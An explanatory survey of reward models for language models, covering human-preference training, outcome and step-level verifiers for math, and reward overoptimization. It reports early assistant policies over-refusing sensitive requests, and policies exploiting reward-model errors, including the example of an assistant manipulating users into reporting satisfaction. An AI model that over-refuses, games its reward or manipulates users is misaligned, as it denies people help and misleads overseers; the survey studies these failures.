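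The team also tested the reward model on pairs with a known difference. When labelers made small improvements to a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and other labelers preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was much less reliable on odd text that a policy might still produce, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. It also favored longer summaries, a bias that later caused problems in chat assistants.

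ROUGE, an existing automatic reward function for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained by imitation, but about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. The learned reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on that policy's summaries.

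Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-weight policy trained on the reward model to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-weight policy copied slightly less than the imitation model it had started from. Better labels may not fully explain this, because Ziegler's group had also seen much less copying on Reddit when it started from an imitation model, 6% of sentences instead of 71%.

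### InstructGPT: rankings of four to nine responses

In 2022, OpenAI extended the method from one task to the range of tasks its customers requested. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained in three steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked responses from the resulting model, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to supply the reward. Most of the prompts came from people who used OpenAI's models through a test page. Nearly half of the prompts asked for some kind of text to be generated, and only about 4% asked for a summary.

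For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, so the 33,000 prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team removed ties. When the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted. If a contractor ranks nine responses, each appears in eight pairs and can contribute to eight updates, so a single pass through the data has some of the effect of eight passes. Keeping all pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses improved held-out accuracy considerably. It also saved computation, because the network scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair.

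How a team handles ties also affects the fit. Christiano's team counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two clips' scores together. Ouyang's team later dropped ties, so the gap between the scores of two tied responses depends only on the other comparisons.

The reward model had 6 billion weights, even for a policy with 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion weights could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. It would also have required much more compute during reinforcement learning, because the team initialized a second network, which predicts how much reward to expect, from the reward model, so both would have had 175 billion weights. In preliminary tests, 6-billion-weight reward models led to equally strong policies.

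Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The team divided them into five groups, trained the reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, to check whether it had learned only the preferences of particular people. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups in the training data, so most of what the model learned carried over to other contractors, although all of them worked under the same employer's instructions.

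Labelers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received examples of the desired behavior in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Labelers who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

As with the copied summaries, some faults could be traced to what the labelers had rewarded. During training, labelers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the finished model usually followed harmful requests. Labelers were also encouraged to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated the answer that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward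 model had learned to give higher scores to hedging in general.

### Practice comparisons before the real ones

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, introduced preference-model pretraining as a way to learn more from each human comparison. ("Preference model" is Anthropic's name for a reward model.) Between ordinary language-model training and training on the final comparisons, the network trains on a large set of comparisons from other sources, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The loss has the same form as before, and only the data and the starting weights for the final stage change.

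The extra stage made the final training significantly more efficient, even when the subjects of the two stages had little in common, as with Stack Exchange answers and Reddit summaries. Good-or-bad labels worked better in the extra stage than detailed rankings. The researchers argue that this is because rankings teach the model strong preferences, which it then has to unlearn, while good-or-bad labels teach it to recognize useful features without committing it to an order. They tested this idea in a small experiment with artificial data. They also made training pairs without ratings by labeling a text written by a person as better than one written by a model, and these pairs worked well too.

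### Helpful and harmless

Anthropic used this extra stage in its next project, a chat assistant meant to be helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for the two goals. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. For helpfulness, they asked for help with any text task and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, which counted as the rejected one in training.

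The team took the opposite approach to quality control from Stiennon's team. It let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and selected them by how well they wrote, not by how often they agreed with the researchers. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Crowdworkers could also say how strongly they preferred a response. The team dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight in the loss.

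A reward model trained on only one of the two datasets did much worse than guessing on the other. Refusing is often the best response to a harmful request but the worst response to an ordinary one, so a model trained on only one kind of request learns a rule that fails on the other. Training on both datasets mostly solved this, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the response. Larger reward models handled the mixture better and were less sensitive to the proportions of the two datasets.

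The problem returned when the team trained a policy. Early versions gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data. A policy can score very well on harmlessness by learning to recognize and decline harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The data also contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to change the user's mind, because crowdworkers had always continued the conversation with the more harmful response. The team partly corrected the imbalance by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have crowdworkers choose the better response in both tasks. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness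 but replaced those for harmlessness with AI-generated labels.

### Calibration and fresh data

Besides held-out accuracy, Bai and colleagues checked calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities matched raters' actual choices. The reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated. The one trained on both datasets was slightly underconfident, meaning that raters chose its higher-scoring response somewhat more often than it predicted.

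If the reward model is calibrated, a policy whose responses score 1.0 higher than before should win about 73% of comparisons with its earlier version. Bai and colleagues found that calibration held only within the range of scores they had tested. When both responses scored high, the reward model was less accurate, partly because such responses are harder to tell apart and partly because the training data contained few of them.

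To fix this, they collected more data on responses with high scores. About once a week for five weeks, they had crowdworkers talk to the latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on the combined data. The weekly cycle kept the data close to the policy's current behavior without the interleaved processes that had caused trouble for Ziegler's team. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions at once to keep the comparisons varied.

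The new comparisons were harder for the final reward model, whose held-out accuracy was 74% on pairs from the original model, 70% on pairs picked by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on pairs from the weekly policies. Lower accuracy can therefore result from better responses rather than a worse reward model. To separate the benefit of newer data from the benefit of more data, the team trained one policy on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on an equal number drawn evenly from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

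Despite fresh data and good calibration, the reward model still made mistakes on unfamiliar text. On a set of test comparisons written by Anthropic researchers, it picked the intended answer 86% of the time, above the average human score of 75%. Its few confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the first response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The second is a fluent explanation with several errors, including the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that it erred because people had written these responses, while all its training data came from models.

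### Llama 2: two reward models and a margin

In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistant, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because these goals can conflict. According to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), both started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they had the same knowledge. With separate models, a comparison about safety cannot change the helpfulness score. The developers balance the two goals after training the reward models, when they combine the two scores into one reward.

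The margin in Llama 2's loss, written m below, put to use the strength of each preference, which Stiennon's and Bai's teams had recorded but left out:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

*Llama 2* (2023) compared two sets of margins for four levels of preference. The small set ran from 1 for the strongest preference through 2/3 and 1/3 to 0 for the weakest, and the large set ran from 3 to 0. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1.1 higher than the other, the ordinary loss is 0.29. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.64 and a margin of 3 raises it to 2.04, so training pushes harder to widen the gap than it would with the ordinary loss.

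In Meta's tests, the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and a larger margin helped more. It also pushed the scores toward two extremes, which harms calibration. For example, if three quarters of raters prefer response A and every rater's choice carries a margin of 1, the gap between the two scores settles at about 1.8 instead of 1.1. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap of 1.8 to a preference of 86%, although only 75% of raters chose A.

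### What remains in the guides of 2025 and 2026

Although Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists it as a common extension of the loss. The guide's standard design is the same kind of scalar reward model that Stiennon's team used in 2020, and its sample code starts from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Lambert also keeps the OpenAI projects' single pass through the data and shared batch for each prompt. Both works are handbooks, so they are better evidence of common practice than of what any one company does with its largest models.

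## 2021 to 2025: reward models trained from answers known to be right or wrong

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paid people to compare summaries and chat responses because these have no answer key. Textbook math problems come with a key, so a program can grade a solution by checking its final number. But the program can't grade an answer to a new question that has no key yet. Because it checks only the final number, it also can't find the step where a solution went wrong, and it passes solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

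Researchers therefore use the answer key during training to label solutions to old problems as right or wrong. A reward model learns to predict these labels from the text alone, and can then score solutions to problems that have no answer key.

### One label for a whole solution

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tried this on GSM8K, their new set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Language models of the time wrote solutions from left to right and rarely recovered from a mistake. Fine-tuning a model to imitate written solutions helped, but accuracy rose slowly with model size. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that a model fine-tuned this way would need 10^16 weights to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3.

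The team fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labeled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. They stopped fine-tuning after two passes through the data because further training made the sampled solutions too alike. They then trained a second GPT-3 model, which they called a verifier, to predict the labels. Researchers now call this kind of model an outcome reward model.

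The verifier makes a prediction after every token. If z is the label of a solution with T tokens, and p_t is the predicted probability after token t that the answer will be right, the loss is

loss = (1/T) × [(p_1 − z)² + (p_2 − z)² + … + (p_T − z)²]

The form that Lambert treats as standard replaces the squares with cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ_t [z log p_t + (1 − z) log(1 − p_t)]

If the solution is wrong, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.81 under the first formula and 2.30 under the second. Cobbe and colleagues found that the choice between the two made almost no difference. Neither loss needs pairs of responses. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the output has a fixed meaning, so 0.9 is a predicted 90% chance of a right answer on any problem.

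All tokens in a solution share one label, so a correct first step gets the label 0 if the solution fails and 1 if it succeeds. If 75% of the solutions that begin with the same step end with the right answer, the loss is lowest when the verifier predicts 0.75 after that step.

Cobbe and colleagues point out that such a prediction is a value function, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of the reward still to come. But developers use an outcome reward model to grade finished solutions, so they usually read only its prediction at the last token. They use a value function to estimate what the current policy will achieve from an unfinished solution, and they keep updating it during training because a better policy succeeds more often from the same partial solution.

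Predicting at every token is harder than judging the complete solution once, and the verifier trained to do so learned more slowly at first. It eventually outperformed a verifier that made a single prediction, which soon overfitted. The researchers suspect that the extra predictions lead the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, closed most of the gap between the two verifiers.

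The team used best-of-n sampling, drawing 100 solutions per test problem from the fine-tuned model and choosing the one the verifier scored highest. The two models, with 6 billion weights each, together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights. The best system solved 55% of the problems, which OpenAI said was nearly twice as many as fine-tuned GPT-3 solved. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, because it overfitted to the answers.

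Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. With more solutions to choose from, there is a greater chance that one of them is a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. A small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model did much better than the reverse, which suggested to the team that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues.

The estimate of 10^16 weights soon proved too high. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights that scored 68.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on synthetic problems, and 81.5% with a verifier.

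### Labels for every step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested whether it helps to label the steps as well. They trained two reward models for GSM8K, an outcome reward model on final answers and a process reward model on people's judgments of individual steps. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, if there was one. The team labeled the steps before the mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning, they had labels for 1,560 solutions.

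They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often at least one step was wrong. A model fine-tuned on written solutions and sampled 96 times per problem gave these results:

| How the team chose the answer | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
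| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a great deal, but the step labels added little. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the disagreement among annotators.

One reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that this result may be specific to math, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

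The experiments also gave a reason to train a reward model even where an answer key exists. When the team trained a policy from a few worked examples with the answer check as its reward, 12.4% of its solutions with right answers contained a faulty step, such as multiplying by two because "there are 2 days in a day". Using the outcome reward model as the reward instead lowered this to 5.5%. Because the reward model's scores are probabilities, a system can also decline to answer when its best solution scores low. Skipping 30% of the problems this way cut the share of wrong answers from 14.1% to 2.7%.

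Six months later, OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used GPT-4 and MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Their labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. The team collected about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. With the neutral steps counted as positive or negative, the loss for a solution with K labeled steps is

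loss = −Σ_i [z_i log p_i + (1 − z_i) log(1 − p_i)], for i = 1 to K

where z_i is the label of step i, and p_i is the predicted probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. If a solution goes wrong at step 3, an outcome reward model learns from the labels 0, 0, 0 and a process reward model from 1, 1, 0.

To rank solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into one score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the predicted probability that every step is correct. They also tried taking the lowest score, on the view that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. Choosing the solution with the highest product gave the right answer on 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 77.6% when they used the lowest score. Multiplying slightly favors short solutions. If every step scores 0.97, a five-step solution gets 0.86 and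 a twenty-step solution gets 0.54.

The 78.2% comes from choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. The process reward model beat the outcome reward model at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number increased. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than a majority vote, and on the easiest problems it got slightly worse with more solutions. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition math, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

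These two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had more than ten times as many, while the process model's labelers had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model scored highly. To compare the two kinds of labels fairly, the team used its large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Step labels still worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large model than from the answer key, because the large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

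The simulated rater also let the team measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. Each label was about 2.6 times as useful when the team chose mostly high-scoring solutions with wrong answers as when it chose solutions at random. The reward model has certainly missed at least one mistake in any high-scoring solution with a wrong answer. Christiano's team, by contrast, had gained little by picking clips on which its reward models disagreed.

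Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Uesato's results mainly to the amount of data. In their experiments, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better as the team added more. Uesato's team had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while its outcome model learned from 96 solutions to each of some 7,000 problems. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so learning that one is wrong adds little unless the model also learns where the error is. GPT-4's strength is a less likely explanation, since the smaller models also benefited from step labels.

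### Step labels without people

Few teams could afford 800,000 human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced step labels from the answer key instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model called the completer finish it several times, and checked the final answers. With N completions, a step gets one of two labels:

soft label = (number of completions with the right answer) / N

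hard label = 1 if at least one completion has the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose a farmer packs four boxes of 12 eggs, breaks 6 eggs, sells the rest for $2 each and pays a market fee of $20. A model computes 48 eggs in step 1, 42 eggs in step 2, $94 in step 3 and $74 in step 4. The right answer is $64. The completer finishes the solution eight times from the end of step 2 and reaches $64 six times, so step 2 has a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. From the end of step 3 it never reaches $64, because every completion builds on $94, so both labels for step 3 are 0 and the method places the error there.

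Step 2 is entirely correct, although its soft label is 0.75. The label measures how likely the completer is to succeed from there, which depends on the completer as well as on the step. It can mislead in both directions:

- **A correct step can look wrong.** If the rest of the problem is hard and the completer succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail with a probability of 43%.
- **A wrong step can look correct.** The completer may notice the mistake or reach the right number by luck. If this happens 10% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with a probability of 57%, and at least one of 32 with a probability of 97%.

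More completions make the soft label more precise, but they also give a wrong step more chances to get a hard label of 1. When Wang and colleagues checked the method against 160 GSM8K steps they labeled by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

Math-Shepherd used eight completions per step to label the steps of about 440,000 solutions, and trained its reward model on the hard labels. When the reward model chose among 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B, its choice was correct on 47.0% of the MATH test problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, it beat the outcome reward model by only 0.7 points.

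Wang and colleagues also used their reward model to train a policy, giving a reward after each step instead of only at the end. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. But when they used the same reward model to choose among the improved policy's solutions to MATH problems, it did worse than a majority vote (41.1% against 42.3%). They concluded that the reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy.

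In Math-Shepherd's tests on MATH, a reward model trained on automatic labels selected better solutions than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the automatically labeled dataset, which was four times as large and contained solutions that resembled those of the models they tested. But they checked only whether the selected solution had the right final answer.

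### Testing whether the models find mistakes

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen group, tested error-finding directly. The team collected 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to math problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training in math marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The team kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30%.

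A reward model has to name the first wrong step or report that all steps are correct. Its score, called F1, combines its accuracy a on flawed solutions with its accuracy b on correct ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that approves every solution gets an F1 of zero, even though it is right about all the correct ones. On the hardest problems, the Math-Shepherd model recognized 73.0% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 14.2% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 23.8.

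The experts also found wrong steps that an answer check would miss. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Uesato's team had used GSM8K, where such solutions were least common.

The Qwen group had run into trouble with its own step-level models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of step labels, using best-of-8 sampling on seven math tests as well as ProcessBench:

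| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions from each step | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgments by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (OpenAI's labels) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite order, although the gaps in best-of-8 accuracy are small and a majority vote beat all three, at 66.2%. Best-of-n sampling gives full credit for a right answer with faulty steps, so rejecting such a solution does not improve a reward model's result. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning a reward model on this test alone produces scores that depend mostly on the answer. Several openly available process reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

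They attribute the weakness of completion-based labels to confusing two quantities. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, but completions measure the chance of eventual success, which is a value function. The difference also affects how developers should combine step scores. If a model trained on completions gives 0.75 after each of four steps, it predicts a 75% chance of eventual success each time, and multiplying the scores to get 0.32 counts the same 25% chance of failure four times. Using the last score worked best for such models, while the product and the minimum worked well for models trained on human or language-model judgments.

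To fix this, the group kept a solution only if the first error was at the same step according to both the completions and a language model. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and the reward model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the language model's judgments. The step labels helped much more with finding mistakes than with picking right answers. The finished version, with 72 billion weights, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while an outcome reward model of the same size scored 38.9. In best-of-8 sampling, the two scored 69.3% and 68.9%.

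Even this model caught the mistake in only 58.1% of the ProcessBench solutions that had a faulty step but reached the right answer. Its overall score was lower than that of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 87.9 when simply asked to criticize each step. This was an early sign that verifiers that reason in text could outperform those that only output scores.

### Step-level models in 2026

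Good step labels are still scarce. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares models on ProcessBench and reports the best overall result for the Qwen group's 2025 model, which had the advantage of large-scale step labels. The paper's own method did better than that model on the MATH problems. A model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly.

Newer tests go beyond finding the first mistake. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench also labels the type of error in each step, and MR-Ben covers medicine, biology, chemistry, physics, logic and code as well as math.

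Researchers have also begun to train step-level models outside math. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a model that checks each step of a biology laboratory protocol and predicts the type of error. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with systems that look up documents while they reason. A step in these systems can be logically sound but unsupported by the retrieved text, so the reward model has to check both the logic and the support. *PRO-Step* notes that most research still concerns formal reasoning, where a step is either valid or not.

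The actions of an AI agent are seldom so clear-cut. An agent looking for a bug may sensibly open a file that turns out to be irrelevant. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers therefore have to estimate an action's quality from the outcome of the task. As with Math-Shepherd, this yields a value function instead of a judgment of the action itself. Repeating the task from the middle is also harder for agents, because a program can copy a half-written solution eight times but can't easily undo an order the agent has placed.

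*VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step scores as the main reward when training a policy, because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. DeepSeek had already decided against step-level models for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with programmed checks on each step. It also cites work that trains step-level models on labels from formal verification tools, which need neither human annotators nor a completer.

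## 2022 to 2026: what happens when a policy is trained hard against its reward model

Policies can exploit a reward model's errors outside math too, as OpenAI found in its 2020 work on summarization. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that moved slightly away from the starting model improved. As policies moved further, the reward model predicted more gains but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, while the team's two final policies had divergences of 14 and 18.

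When the team used ROUGE, the word-overlap score, to pick summaries in best-of-n sampling, quality peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level than with the learned reward model.

Using human labelers to find when overoptimization begins is expensive, because they must make enough new comparisons at every stage of training to detect a small change in quality.

### A gold reward model in place of people

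Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using the 6-billion-weight reward model from InstructGPT as a gold reward model. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

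The policy was trained to raise the proxy score and never received the gold score, which served as the truth. The researchers could compute the gold score for any response, so they could track both scores throughout. They shifted both so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million weights picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on single questions are erratic, and from 30,000 samples the proxy picked an answer about potholes with a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of samples grows.

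### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the average gold score for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

Each method has its own fitted coefficients a and b. In the best-of-n formula, a is the gain in gold score per unit of d at the start, and b is the rate at which further optimization reduces that gain. In the reinforcement learning formula, a is the gain per unit of d when d = 1, and b again controls the decline. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold very close to the starting policy.

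For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the responses the starting policy could give by proxy score, and let u be the share that score below a given response. The best of n samples has rank u with a density of n × u^(n−1), while a single sample has a density of 1 at every rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

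The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score.

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n sampling gives these gold scores:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
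| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The peak is a²/(4b), at d = a/(2b). Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, and the decline after the peak is slow because the KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1.48 at a KL divergence of 55 and returns to zero at 403.

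Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. The formula then predicted the result of an experiment with up to 60,000 samples well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. A policy can change in ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, so the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization in the two methods. The methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. On that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher gold score at its peak. Stiennon's team had observed something similar with human labelers, who rated the two methods about equally at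 the same average reward.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were more robust. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion weights and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could be held constant across proxy sizes, and only b fell as the proxies grew. The team could therefore predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

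More data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a held-out loss of 0.693. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

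A policy with 6 billion weights started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy therefore didn't find the proxy's errors faster, even though a larger policy might be expected to. The team tested only these two sizes.

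The KL penalty did less than is usually claimed for it. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, while the penalty raised the proxy score. It therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and the researchers don't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

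These experiments measure only the gap between a proxy and its gold model. They don't measure the gap between what raters choose and what people want, which appeared when an OpenAI robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The proxies and the gold model also shared an architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

### Why the gold score falls

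Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected gold score of a response is then

expected gold score = proxy score × V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 1.5. Half of its apparent quality is luck. But a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2, so noise of this kind makes gains smaller than they look without ever turning them into losses.

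Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length in every case. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. In their interpretation, b mostly reflects such failures, while random noise affects a. They therefore take the decrease in b as the proxy gets larger to mean that larger reward models handle unfamiliar responses better.

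*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the gold score can also fall back when the reward model's errors are unbiased at every level of quality. In its example, true quality is normally distributed with mean 0. The reward model judges very good and very bad responses perfectly, but makes large random errors on those within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and under extreme selection the average true quality of the selected responses returns to 0.

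The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's main result is that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A few responses then have enormous scores, and a policy can raise its average reward by producing them slightly more often.

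Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails, some policies reach any average reward at any KL divergence above zero while being no better than the starting policy in true quality. In an invented example, the chance that the starting policy's reward exceeds t is 1/t². One response in a million then has a reward above 1,000, and these responses average 2,000. If the trained policy produces them 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Producing rewards above one million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the reward were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.08 would allow a gain of at most 0.4.

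If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound.

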